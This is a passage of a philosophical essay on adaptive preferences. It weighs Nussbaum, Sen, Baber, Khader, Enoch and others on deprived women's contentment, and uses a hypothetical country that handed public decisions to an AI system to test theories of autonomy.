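If these women lacked only information, we could correct their preferences by providing it. The economist Christopher Bliss would allow experts to do this. Villagers may not realise how unhealthy they are, and Nussbaum compares telling them to giving them eyeglasses. She accepts that this is sometimes the right remedy, but it wouldn't have helped Jayamma much, since she already knew that the men earned more for lighter work. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma lacked the sense that anyone was wronging her, and it is hard to say what further fact about the kiln would have given her that.

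Another economist, John Harsanyi, asks for more than information. He counts a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. But he doesn't describe that state of mind. Nussbaum points out that Vasanti was terrified of her husband and of destitution, and that Jayamma had grown used to thinking of unequal income as women's lot. Neither seems to be in a good state for choosing. But if we require a chooser to be free of fear and traditional hierarchy and to have a sense of her own worth, we rely on a view about how people ought to live. Harsanyi also excludes sadistic and envious preferences because, he argues, we owe one another goodwill as members of a moral community. Nussbaum replies that this is an ideal of respect for persons, and that he did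 not get it by adding up what people want.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tries harder to keep values out. He would count the desires that survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which is repeated reflection on the facts without pressure from prestige, reward or evaluative language. He expects it to remove aversions people learned only from their culture, such as a horror of collecting rubbish or of marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum objects that a love of free speech or a concern for the poor may also have to be taught, and Brandt doesn't want to remove those. Brandt also thinks that a rich man who grew up in the Depression and still eats stale bread to save money has an exaggerated desire to save, but we can't say how much saving is too much without some idea of what money is for.

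Nussbaum makes a similar point with videos produced by members of SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in Ahmedabad. Poor women who watch other poor women working as health workers gain the confidence to try it themselves, and we call this progress. But videos can also convince women that they belong in the house all day or that they were made for abuse, and we wouldn't call that a correction of their preferences. Nussbaum doubts that a purely formal test can tell the two kinds of influence apart. A defender of Harsanyi might answer that they differ in whether the resulting beliefs are true, because women really can become health workers and were not made for abuse. This answer works for beliefs about what women can do, but it is less convincing for beliefs about what they are worth, which are the beliefs Nussbaum thinks years of neglect had damaged.

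Nussbaum has a good case that Harsanyi and Brandt rely on values they did not find in people's existing preferences. But this doesn't show that we need a list of goods. We could instead admit the values openly and describe the conditions of fair choice more carefully, as some philosophers do. She thinks any such procedure we could accept would contain so many values that it would amount to a list anyway.

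### A list or a public debate

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity and play. The tenth is control over one's environment. Its political half is the ability to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, with protection for free speech and association. She intends the list as a basis for constitutional guarantees, which a country owes its citizens whether or not they ask for them.

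Nussbaum would guarantee basic liberties before citizens ask for them, because tradition and intimidation can affect people's preference for those liberties too. If a government granted only the liberties that its citizens demanded, the most frightened citizens might end up with the fewest. So refusing to criticise existing desires may sound democratic but serve democracy badly. She also quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who once favoured a preference-based approach to law but came to regard it as "a potential menace to basic liberties". Under that approach, if enough people strongly want a small minority to be silent, their satisfaction could outweigh the minority's loss. A guaranteed right to speak and take part doesn't depend on that comparison.

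Sen agrees that political participation is valuable but does not endorse a fixed list of capabilities. He leaves their selection and relative importance to public reasoning. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, he says that functionings are too diverse to measure on one scale, so people have to evaluate them. He adds that political change may consist partly in making people face questions about how to do so. *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023) describes his high expectations of "voice" and reasoning democracy.

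Marta's country is a difficult case for this proposal. Its citizens can still argue in cafés and newspapers about whether they need elections, but nobody has to act on the result, and most of those arguing have grown used to the present arrangement. The handover has weakened the procedure that Sen would use to judge it. Nussbaum avoids this difficulty because she thinks the country owes Marta a say in its decisions, whatever Marta tells the pollster.

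Nussbaum has to defend her list to people who disagree with it. She relies mainly on a philosophical argument about what a decent human life requires. People's desires add some support, because she expects the list largely to match what they would want if they were informed, unafraid and aware of their own worth. But if Marta and most of her neighbours meet all of those conditions and still don't want to vote, voting's place on the list loses that support and depends on the philosophical argument alone.

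### From silence to authority

The fact that people do not complain does not establish that their satisfaction is a poor measure of their welfare. Even if it is a poor measure, it does not follow that others may decide what is good for them.

Silence alone doesn't discredit anyone's satisfaction. If we took complaints as a sign of deprivation and silence as a sign of deeper deprivation, no answer could persuade us that people were doing well. We need evidence besides their answers that they are badly off, and a reason to think they would keep quiet even if they were. Sen has both in Bihar, because many people died young and few had a doctor to tell them what was wrong. Jayamma's low wage is a fact, but Nussbaum needs a moral judgement to call it unjust. We may have a reason to expect silence from Marta, since living without elections for twenty years could have made her indifferent to them,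 but we have no agreed evidence that she is worse off.

Even if a deprived woman's satisfaction is a poor measure of her well-being, other people may have a worse one. And even a good measure wouldn't give them the right to decide for her.

Sen resists the last step by separating a person's well-being from her agency, which covers all the goals she pursues, including those unrelated to her own welfare. He warns against seeing a woman as a "patient" rather than an "agent", and he expects women's own political and economic activity to do much to change their position. He also avoids dismissing what people say about themselves, noting in *Objectivity and Position* that a doctor can hardly diagnose a pain that the patient doesn't feel. And he argues that criticism of a society can come from inside it. Some people who live where men hold all the skilled jobs still don't conclude that women are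 incapable of them.

Nussbaum rejects what she calls platonism, the view that people's actual desires play no part in justifying anything as good. She limits her argument to basic political principles, so it doesn't justify anyone in running Jayamma's household. Most importantly, she wants governments to secure capabilities and leave functionings to individual choice. The elder sister with the bicycle has all that Nussbaum would ask for her, even if she never goes to town. Nussbaum claims only that this avoids paternalism "to some extent", which seems right, since someone still has to decide which opportunities a government must provide.

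Her solution works best for things a person can decline without affecting anyone else. If a village gets a clinic, a woman who distrusts doctors can stay at home. Elections are different because the country has to choose one arrangement for everyone, and the winners also govern the people who didn't vote. If the country brought elections back for the people who want them, Marta could choose not to take part, but an elected council would run her hospital anyway.

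## Does discounting contentment deny the agency of subordinated people?

Nussbaum is describing Jayamma's mind as well as her wages when she says that Jayamma lacked the sense that anyone was wronging her. Feminist philosophers disagree about such descriptions. Some think we need them, because otherwise a woman's willingness to serve would count in favour of the arrangement in which she serves. Others find them insulting to women who fully understand their situation and are doing what they can with it.

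### The wife who always gives way

The philosopher Thomas Hill invented the best-known example, the Deferential Wife. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see and willingly moves to another city for his career. Hill makes clear that she doesn't do this in exchange for concessions from him. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

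A deferential wife is an awkward case for the preference-satisfaction view. Suppose her husband's desire to move has strength 3 and her desire to stay near her friends has strength 4. If only these desires count, they should stay. But she also wants him to have his way, with strength 5. Adding this to his desire makes moving win 8 to 4, so his preference is in effect counted twice.

It is hard to say that the wife lacks autonomy. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to have no mixed feelings. Susan Babbitt replies that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of herself, and that the concept of autonomy doesn't apply to such a self. Hill's own diagnosis is narrower. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) recalls his earlier suggestion that servile people fail to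 appreciate their equal basic rights, because they either don't know they have them or value them too little. A wife who packs the boxes might look the same to her neighbours, but she would not be servile in this sense if she knew she had the right to refuse and valued that right.

Ann Cudd extends the worry from one imaginary marriage to whole social groups. She writes that oppressed people have "deformed desires" when they come to want what oppresses them and turn away from goods, and even needs, that they would otherwise want. The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about her looks and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. Nobody has stopped her from leaving her hair alone, so her situation differs somewhat from the fox's, but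 she may not be able to leave it alone and still feel that she looks right.

Cudd's concern is partly practical. She explains in her Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Khader's 2011 book on adaptive preferences that people who prefer oppressive conditions act in ways that keep those conditions going. Reformers also hesitate, because it seems cruel or unfair to take from the oppressed what they say they prefer.

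Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that deformed desires pass the usual tests of a rational desire. These tests require full information and the absence of psychosis, and the Deferential Wife may well be sane and well informed. Superson therefore adds a condition inspired by Kant, on which deformed desires have features that make it irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth to adopt them.

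This condition excludes the wife's deference, and it openly states the kind of value that Nussbaum accuses Harsanyi and Brandt of relying on without acknowledging it. But it is hard to apply to real people. Hill invented the wife, so he can stipulate that she undervalues her rights. When a real neighbour moves house for her husband's job, we see the move but have to guess whether she undervalues hers.

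### Under the burqa

Narayan (2002) thinks people often guess badly about others, especially women in other countries. *Minds of Their Own* describes two imaginary figures that recur in these discussions. The "prisoner of patriarchy" veils only because someone forces her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" veils because she endorses everything about the practice. The Sufi Pirzadi women, who live in seclusion and veil in public, resemble neither.

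Many of the women complain at length about the burqa and seclusion. The burqa makes them dizzy in hot weather, they trip into drains because they can't see properly, and they joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They call themselves frogs in a well, because seclusion has left them ignorant of much that happens around them. Yet for many the burqa is part of who they are, and going without it would bother them more than the heat does. It is also useful, since a woman in a hurry can wear it over her old housework clothes. She can also tell her husband she is going to the bazaar, go to the cinema with a friend instead, and pass him in the street unrecognized.

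Narayan takes up Kandiyoti's idea of bargaining and says that such a woman chooses a "bundle of elements". She wants only some of them but lacks the power to separate them. Narayan asks feminists to notice both the constraint and the choice. She adds that people may see blatant oppression more clearly than the subtle kind, in which case a Pirzadi woman could understand her position better than Benson's student understands hers. In *The Muslim woman*, the anthropologist Abu-Lughod makes a related criticism of Western feminists who speak on behalf of Muslim women, saying they assume that a person's desires must conflict with her society's expectations.

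Narayan mainly objects to state coercion. She argues that a government that forces women to unveil subjects them to surveillance and terror, just as one that forces them to veil does. She asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up and standing over them while they scrub their faces. She worries that demanding theories of autonomy encourage such policies, because if we respect only autonomous choices and set the standard high, many women's choices lose their protection. So she proposes a "thin" standard, on which a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and nobody is coercing her outright. A choice can meet this standard even if it was her only morally palatable option.

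That seems a good rule for the police, and Narayan doesn't offer it as a measure of how well someone's life is going. It would be a poor one, since nearly everyone who has settled into a subordinate position would pass. She also welcomes policies that give women more education, jobs and rights. Her point about bundles is also a reason to be careful with reports of contentment. If a survey asks a Pirzadi woman only whether she accepts veiling, she may say yes, and the researcher won't hear about the drains.

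### Three options, one of them missing

Baber also defends these women's rationality, but she does so because she thinks adaptive preferences are rare among the poor women in this literature. She thinks critics find them so often because they confuse preferring something with yearning for it. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose something, given the relevant information. Baber uses her own diet as an example. She no longer craves cheese and walks past it in the supermarket, but she would choose it at once if it stopped making her gain weight.

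Her argument is easiest to follow through the example of a woman whose husband beats her and who believes, with good reason, that she would be destitute without him.

| Her ranking | Option | Can she have it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A home and no beatings | No |
| 2 | A home and occasional beatings | Yes |
| 3 | No home and no beatings | Yes |

Her staying shows that she prefers the marriage to the street, but she could still rank a safe home first, second or last. An observer who concludes that she has come to prefer her marriage to a safe home has no evidence for this, because nobody offered her one. Vasanti left once her family took her in, so she had evidently ranked the safe home first.

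If Baber is right, a preference-satisfaction theorist can criticise Jayamma's situation without discounting any of her preferences. She is getting her second choice, and she would be better off with her first even if she has stopped thinking about it. Discounting might hurt her. Suppose a better job would be worth 10 to her, her job at the brick kiln is worth 4, and having no job is worth 0. Her neighbours would gain 3 from closing the smoky kiln. At full weight, her preference for keeping the job outweighs theirs, 4 to 3. If we halve it because it looks adaptive, it falls to 2, the kiln closes, and she is left with no job, her worst option. Baber would give her preference full weight and try to get her the better job.

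Surveys about wife-beating seem to count against Baber's view. She cites a global survey in which at least a third of women in 19 countries agreed that it can be acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and in Rwanda 96 per cent said the practice can be justified. But the question was whether a husband "is justified" in various situations, and Baber suggests that a woman who knows no other code of conduct may take this as a question about the local rules. The answers can also change fast. The share of women who accepted the practice fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013 in Nigeria, and from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period in Benin. Schooling beyond primary level and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. In many of the countries, women who worked for pay were at least as likely to justify beating as those who didn't, contrary to what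 Sen's account of paid work would lead us to expect.

These trends fit Baber's reading, but they would look the same if women had once approved of beating and then changed their minds. Other research supports her suspicion of the surveys more directly. *A Survey Experiment of Womens Attitudes About Intimate Partner Violence Against Women* (2018) notes that women in Bangladesh often justify such violence in surveys, but some have spoken unfavourably of it in long interviews. They may be reluctant to dissent in front of an interviewer, although US research found little connection between people's general tendency to give socially desirable answers and what they said about wife-beating. *Inside the Kin Network* (2026), a study of Pakistan, cites an experiment in rural Bangladesh in which women's answers varied with what the wife in the question had done. It suggests that acceptance may be a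 strategic adaptation to the constraints women live under, and need not mean approval.

Women in a neighbourhood also influence one another's views of partner violence. Dhamija, Mookerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes and Norms About Intimate Partner Violence*, estimated this effect using a national survey of India. To separate influence from similarity, they used differences in how many of a woman's neighbours had been exposed to violence between their parents. When average acceptance in the neighbourhood rose by one standard deviation, a woman's own acceptance rose by 0.36 standard deviations. Baber could say that women are reporting the local code, and Cudd could say that they have absorbed it. The estimate doesn't support one interpretation over the other, but both philosophers should agree that whether a woman says she accepts partner violence is weak evidence of how she would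 rank a life with beatings against one without.

Baber fairly criticizes Nussbaum for speculating about Jayamma's concept of her rights without having discussed it with her, but Baber also speculates when she says Jayamma would jump at a better job. And because Baber defines a preference by what someone would choose with all the relevant information, she can nearly always say that a contented woman would choose differently if she knew more.

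Seeing people take a better option when it is offered doesn't settle Baber's dispute with Elster. The fox in Elster's example jumps for the grapes when they come within reach. Elster would say its desire disappeared and came back, while Baber says it was disposed to jump all along. People who have a better option and don't take it provide better evidence that preferences have changed. Baber's example is the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. They became attached to their captors, rejected help from officials and went on defending the robbers after they were free. One hostage telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with them. Baber accepts that the hostages' preferences really changed, though someone who expects the police to storm the vault may also have ordinary reasons for wanting to leave with the robbers. She thinks such changes are as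 rare among deprived women as among hostages. Her evidence is that the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options when they got them, but these women are a small and unrepresentative sample.

### What deprived people still want

Khader accepts that adaptive preferences exist but objects to the idea that people who have them have too little autonomy. *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* begins with development experts who say that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because they are unable to make decisions about their lives, or that girls in Vietnam can't imagine expressing their own opinions. Such explanations can misdirect help, because a girl whose parents can't pay the school fees will have to leave however decisive she is.

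According to Cudd's review, Khader warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may take a choice for a deep preference when the person is only making the best of a bad situation, which is Baber's point. They may treat living well as a single quantity and miss that someone is giving up one part of it to protect another. In Khader's example, a woman risks HIV infection because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband, and she depends on him for income and physical security. A health worker who thinks only about infection may believe she doesn't care what happens to herself. Finally, outsiders may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

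Khader also argues that people adapt selectively. They stop wanting some of what is good for them but still want the rest, as Jayamma did when she put up with her wages but defended her bodily integrity. People can draw on their remaining wants to resist, and outsiders can build on them too. Selective adaptation is also a good reason not to discount all of a person's preferences. If we had classified Jayamma as someone with damaged preferences and halved the weight of them all, we would have halved the weight of her demand that nobody touch her against her will.

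Khader's case against the autonomy theories is more disputable. On some of these theories, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how the person formed it, and Khader finds each version implausible, useless for development work or morally objectionable. On others, certain preferences can't be autonomous because of their content. She thinks these would lead aid workers to encourage people simply to abandon their existing values. She concludes that an adaptive preference is faulty because it doesn't fit with a flourishing life, and she bases her own test on that idea.

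Cudd replies that Khader derives a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about what it would be right or useful to tell people. This criticism is fair, because a patient may be confused even if his doctor has excellent reasons not to tell him so. But Khader's practical point holds. Even if the woman who risks infection does lack autonomy in some sense, we would still have to find out whether she needs a different view of herself or a separate income.

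### What other people make of her

Philosophers on both sides rely on their own sense of which women are acting freely. In *An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives*, Chakrabarty, Eskins and colleagues (2024) gave members of the public a story about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents judged whether her attitudes were adaptive, rational, free and a reflection of her identity, what the right course of action was, and who was to blame. The researchers varied the story's cultural setting to see whether it affected these judgments.

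Respondents often thought that the woman had adaptive attitudes, and they tended to see those attitudes as rational, free and her own. This is closer to Khader's view than to Superson's. The story's cultural setting had no detectable effect, so respondents showed no sign of thinking a woman from one culture less free than a woman from another, although a single story is limited evidence for this. Respondents' gender and political orientation did affect their judgements. These results don't settle whether women in her position are in fact free, since the public, like philosophers, can be wrong about that.

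The study also found some tendency to blame the victim. Someone who thinks that a beaten woman chose to stay could easily come to think that the beatings are partly her own fault. Anyone who defends these women's agency needs to explain why that doesn't follow.

### Good choices from unjust menus

Whether a choice is reasonable depends on the chooser's options, while whether those options are just depends on why she has no others. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has chosen well, but the robber can't use that as a defence. Nor can a violent husband defend himself by saying that his wife chose well in staying. Even if a Pirzadi woman has sound reasons to veil, they don't justify making her reputation depend on it.

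So Elster's modest conclusion, that the satisfaction a restriction produces can't justify it, doesn't depend on his psychological account. It holds even for someone who, unlike his fox, knows what she is doing. Whoever drafted the handover in Marta's country tied good hospitals to the end of elections. Marta may be right to accept the two together, but that doesn't explain why she couldn't have had both the hospitals and the vote. A critic of the handover can say this without calling her a dupe.

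People who would keep their subordination even if they had better options are a harder case. Baber allows that some women may know all about other ways of life and still prefer a code that subordinates them. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) criticizes the usual explanation of women's complicity for assuming that people move towards flourishing unless something imposed on them gets in the way. The paper argues that such impositions don't account for every case. The Deferential Wife may be one of the exceptions, because if she had more options, she would ask her husband which one to take.

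Microcredit, the practice of making small loans to poor people, is a more realistic case. Lenders hoped that women with their own money would depend less on men. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber satisfactorily explains why some borrowers still preferred subordination after they got their loans. It focuses on women who pretend to be subordinate to men because they want both the loan and the social and economic benefits of being a proper wife. It describes this as a crisis of identity, because the women depend on two kinds of recognition that make conflicting demands. It argues that a life of pretence keeps them from freeing themselves and blurs the line between rational choice and rationalization, which is coming to see an unwelcome fact more favourably because one is stuck with it.

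Baber could answer that the loan offered women only an income. A woman might most want an income together with her neighbours' respect and no need to defer, and still not have that option. If so, her pretence is part of the best combination she can get, as is going to the cinema in a burqa. Earning money can even make the rest of her situation worse. Khader discusses a woman whose husband becomes more violent because she earns more, and Cudd replies that such a woman needs both the income and protection from the violence. So the borrowers' behaviour doesn't show that they would turn down equality if they could keep their standing. It does show that money alone may not reveal what a woman wanted all along, and that Baber's prediction is hard to test until someone can offer income, respect and freedom from deference together.

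Some of these women may nevertheless mean what they say. We can then give their wishes full weight in decisions about their own lives, as Narayan would, and still ask, as Cudd suggests, how their preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. The Deferential Wife is free to keep deferring to her husband, but if her daughter grows up in a town where everyone expects wives to defer, the daughter can still object to that expectation even though her mother is content.

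## Which test should decide whether a preference counts for less?

The Deferential Wife's daughter might go further and say that her mother's wish to defer should count for less than other people's wishes. She would then need a test that separates this wish from wishes that deserve full weight. Philosophers have proposed many tests, which can give different results for the same person. Some depend on how the person came to have the preference, some on what she now thinks of it, and others on what she prefers or how much power she has over her life.

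We can compare the tests using two variations of Marta's story. In the first, her country held a fair referendum before it delegated public decisions to the AI system, and a majority can vote to end the arrangement at any time. Marta voted for the arrangement and is still content. In the second, nobody can end the arrangement, and the pollster talks to Marta's daughter Lena, who was born after the handover. Lena is content too, and the hospitals are just as good.

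### How the preference arose

Colburn objects to preferences that depend on a covert influence, meaning one that could not work if the person knew about it. A rough way to apply his test is to tell the person where the preference came from and see whether they keep it. This works well for the girl who decided that musicians lead miserable lives after her parents couldn't pay for music college. If she realised that she despises the profession only because she couldn't join it, she would probably find it hard to keep despising it.

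It is less clear why a hidden cause should count against a preference. Suppose a man coaches a children's football team on Saturdays only because he still wants to impress his dead father. If his sister pointed this out, he would be embarrassed and quit. His preference depends on his not knowing its cause, but nothing seems wrong with it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way.

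Colburn's test also misses subordination that people teach openly. If a girl's elders tell her every day that women eat last, and she comes to agree, she knows why she wants to eat last. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a similar case, in which a young woman in a very conservative society goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and she prefers it that way. Enoch distinguishes sovereignty (having the last word on a matter) from nonalienation (living by one's own deep commitments). The woman has the last word on what she eats, but Enoch thinks her commitment to going hungry is not fully hers, because it came from a social order that routinely violates her rights.

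He counts a preference as less than fully autonomous if it was shaped "in the appropriate way" by injustice towards the person who holds it. A fox that stops wanting grapes because they hang too high has suffered no injustice, so its new preference does not have this defect. It would if the fox had been entitled to the grapes and someone had taken them away.

The words "in the appropriate way" are there for cases like this one. A kidnapper locks someone in a room for years with little but a piano. She comes to love playing and keeps it up after her release. The kidnapping caused her love of the piano, but Enoch doesn't think this makes it any less her own. He suggests that the injustice of her confinement had nothing to do with the piano playing, but admits that this doesn't fully explain the difference. Lena's indifference to elections could look like either this case or the hungry woman's,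 since Lena grew up without something and found other interests. It seems closer to the hungry woman's preference, because it concerns the very thing Lena may have had a right to.

Under Enoch's test, a preference is less autonomous if the injustice behind it was more serious, or if that injustice did more than other causes to shape it. If Lena finds politics so dull that she would have ignored elections in any country, her indifference may be her own even though the injustice would also have been enough to produce it. A person can also make a preference shaped by injustice her own, perhaps by understanding how the injustice shaped it and endorsing it anyway. Enoch thinks that her motives for endorsing it must not themselves be shaped by the injustice, which would be hard for the hungry woman to show.

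To apply the test to Lena, we also need to know whether she had a right to a say in public decisions. If she did, it doesn't matter that the handover may have saved enough lives to justify it overall, because Enoch counts injustices even when other considerations outweigh them. If she had no such right, her acceptance passes the test. The more generous our theory of people's rights, the fewer of their preferences will count as fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this and says it is a worry about politics, not about his theory.

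### What the person thinks of it now

Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He would identify them by the person's own appraisal of the preference, regardless of how it was formed. This test is sensible for a man who wanted to be a pilot, failed the eye test and became a teacher. If he thinks it over and is glad that he now prefers teaching, it is hard to see why that preference should count for less.

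It is hard to say how much thinking is enough. Someone can reflect for a minute and endorse preferences that make no sense together, such as ranking tea above coffee, coffee above milk and milk above tea. But if the test requires reflection with full information about every alternative, almost nobody will pass. Lena, for example, has never lived with elections, so she can't know exactly what she is turning down.

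Procedural theories of autonomy develop the same idea. They hold that a preference is a person's own if it has the right relation to her reflection, whatever she prefers. Frankfurt requires her to identify with it wholeheartedly. This explains what is wrong when a smoker wishes she didn't crave cigarettes. But the hungry woman may have no doubts about her preference, and Enoch thinks this would make her less autonomous, because it would show how deeply the oppression has affected her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another counterexample, in which a hypnotist implants both a desire and the person's endorsement of it.

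Marilyn Friedman asks whether a preference matches what the person really cares about on reflection. She considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. If those beliefs are among the woman's deepest concerns, Friedman counts her preference as autonomous, even though staying may reduce her autonomy later. But she warns that reflection is less reliable under coercion, and she regards the woman as less autonomous than someone who rejects subservience altogether.

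A person may have absorbed a norm so completely that reflection never leads her to doubt it. John Christman tries to address this by asking whether she would have resisted the preference if she had paid attention to how it was developing. Benson replies that the student in his example, who spends so much time and money on her looks, would probably not have resisted, because by the time she could think about the fashion industry's standards, she was already judging herself by them.

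Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, asks for a readiness to answer other people, which takes more than skill in argument. A deeply deferential woman may be able to defend her way of life well without feeling that she owes anybody a defence. When others challenge her, she hears the challenge as addressed through her to the person she defers to. Someone who holds herself answerable feels that the challenge is hers to meet. She doesn't have to win the argument, but she must be open to the possibility that she can't defend her commitment.

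Westlund's best example is a pair of fundamentalist women who both accept their subordination. One is prepared to respond to critics, even if they may never convince her, and the other isn't. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. The women may want the same thing and have had the same upbringing, so a test based only on the content or origin of their preferences could miss the difference.

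But a woman who is ready to answer challenges may live where nobody ever makes them. Westlund accepts that she is autonomous, and points out that most of us hold some values that nobody has questioned. That is reasonable for one woman, but it means that everyone in a country could pass the test without anyone having examined the arrangement. Lena and her classmates, for example, might be willing to defend life without elections but never have had to.

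An interviewer could at least challenge Lena by asking whether she would still be content if the AI system closed the hospital that treats her mother. If she tries to answer, or admits that she doesn't know, she is doing what Westlund asks. If she says that only the system can judge such things and tells him to ask it, her deference may be the deep kind. She could also fail by being too sure of herself, because Westlund thinks that a person who can't imagine being wrong is in the grip of her values and doesn't govern herself by them.

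### What she prefers and what power she has

Strongly substantive theories of autonomy hold that some preferences can't be autonomous because of their content. A preference to be a slave is the usual example. Under these theories, the Deferential Wife's preference can count as non-autonomous no matter how carefully she has reflected on it.

As a counterexample, Enoch imagines a woman who goes hungry for her husband's sake purely out of love, in a place where nobody expects this of wives. Her situation may not be ideal, but her preference is plausibly her own, even though it has the same content as the first hungry woman's. He also considers the reverse case, in which someone uses unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one. The new preference still isn't fully the person's own, even though its content is fine.

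Weaker substantive theories require the person to have a certain attitude to herself. Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him and his profession, so she comes to share his opinion for reasons that seem good to her. She can still reason as well as before, but she no longer thinks herself competent to answer for what she does, and Benson concludes that she has lost autonomy. A test of reasoning alone would miss this. But self-worth isn't a reliable guide either, because the student Benson describes may feel quite competent to defend her beauty treatments by the standards she has absorbed.

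The philosopher Marina Oshana argues that an autonomous person must have real power and authority over matters central to her life, as well as command over her own motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Oshana's example of a woman under the Taliban who may not support herself, has no legal custody of her children and can't travel without a male relative. Oshana says this woman is not autonomous, even if she endorses her situation. Neither is a serf whose lord controls his daily life. But a newly released prisoner who is competent to run his life is autonomous, even if he would like to go back to prison.

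These examples show why it isn't enough to ask people how they feel. But Oshana's test applies to a person's whole life, and it doesn't tell us which of her preferences to discount. A serf who lacks autonomy in this sense may still have preferences that are his own, such as wanting to grow barley rather than rye. If we discounted everything he wanted because of his position, we would also discount his wish to leave the manor. The people with the least power would then have the least influence on any decision about their welfare.

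Critics also doubt that severe constraint always destroys autonomy. Diana Meyers mentions people who thrive on defying their society's norms, and it seems odd to say they don't govern themselves. Khader (2020) objects that the case for building social conditions into autonomy relies heavily on intuitions that not all feminists share. Some see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others see the same person as a central example of its loss. Oshana accepts that her account is in a sense "perfectionist", meaning it relies on an ideal of how people should live, and allows that other considerations can sometimes outweigh autonomy.

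Khader's own test is based on harm. Her 2011 book, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing and that the person formed under conditions that don't favour flourishing. We must also believe that people might be persuaded to change the preference if they examined it and lived in better conditions. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray anyone as a mere victim of circumstances.

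The malnourished women near Mahabubnagar, who began to demand improvements after the government's programme, fit Khader's definition well. Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague. She wants aid workers to start with a minimal version and work out the details with the people concerned.

Khader admits that people who don't want to flourish are difficult for her theory, because her defence of intervention assumes that outsiders and the people they want to help can agree on an aim. The condition about persuasion also seems to exclude the most stubborn cases. If nobody could persuade the hungry woman to eat more, her preference would apparently not be adaptive, even though she would be just as hungry. When someone's choice is reasonable given her options, Khader would change only the options. Cudd, who wrote the review, asks why we should then call the preference adaptive at all.

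### Can an adaptive preference be good for the person who has it?

Khader defines adaptive preferences partly by their conflict with flourishing. Rosa Terlazzo, in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), uses the term differently and argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the perspective of one time in her life and good for her from that of another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change people so deeply that different things become good for them.

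Suppose a girl of eighteen wants to study engineering, but her family arranges a marriage instead. By forty she has raised four children, runs the village school and is no longer interested in engineering. The marriage may have been much worse for her at eighteen than university would have been. But she has since changed in important ways, and her present life may be better for her than an engineer's life would be. If so, she has a justified complaint against her family, but giving her present wishes less weight would not help her.

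Enoch also doubts that we should discount adaptive preferences when we measure welfare, but for a different reason. On a simple view, he says, preferences are like itches, and scratching an itch helps no matter what caused it. On a richer view, a preference is a response to reasons, so its history could affect how much good satisfying it does. But someone who takes this view could just as well look directly at the reasons, so it is unclear why she needs a preference-based theory of welfare. Enoch concludes that a theory that discounts preferences because of their history is possible but probably not well motivated.

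According to Enoch, there is a separate value in living by one's own choices, and a choice that injustice has shaped lacks some or all of that value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satisfying Lena's preference for the present system is worth 5 to her, and that living by her own choice in this part of her life would be worth another 2. If her acceptance fails Enoch's test, she loses some or all of the 2, but we have no reason yet to reduce the 5.

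We often let people make mistakes out of respect for their authorship of their lives, and the failure also weakens this reason to leave her alone. Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous and qualifies it heavily. He holds that the history of a preference is never in itself a reason to interfere, that interventions often fail and have serious drawbacks, and that outsiders may get the history wrong. He also opposes taking away a woman's best option when she is bargaining under constraint.

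### Is adaptation ever the fault?

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey argues that if a preference is defective, something other than adaptation explains the defect. He disagrees with the common view that adaptive preferences are a reason to adjust theories of welfare or justice.

One way to check this is to change one feature of a case at a time. If a hypnotist had given the hungry woman her preference while she had plenty of other options, it would not be adaptive, but it would still be bad for her, and the hypnotist would have wronged her. If we instead keep the adaptation and remove everything else that might be wrong, we get a case like the woman who loves tea because nobody sold coffee where she grew up, and her preference seems fine.

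The tests support Dorsey. Covert influence, the fault in Colburn's test, can occur without any lack of options. For example, it could make someone buy a brand of soap that is on every shelf. Enoch says explicitly that, among adaptive preferences, only those shaped by injustice lack autonomy. In Khader's test the fault is a conflict with flourishing, and in Oshana's it is a lack of power. In each case, adaptation is at most how a person came to have the problem.

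Enoch describes one fault that seems to belong to adaptation itself. Normally we want something because of what it is like. The fox that can't reach the grapes stops wanting them because wanting them is painful, not because of anything about the grapes. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone will pay you to believe it. He calls such considerations reasons of the wrong kind, though he notes that philosophers disagree about exactly which reasons these are.

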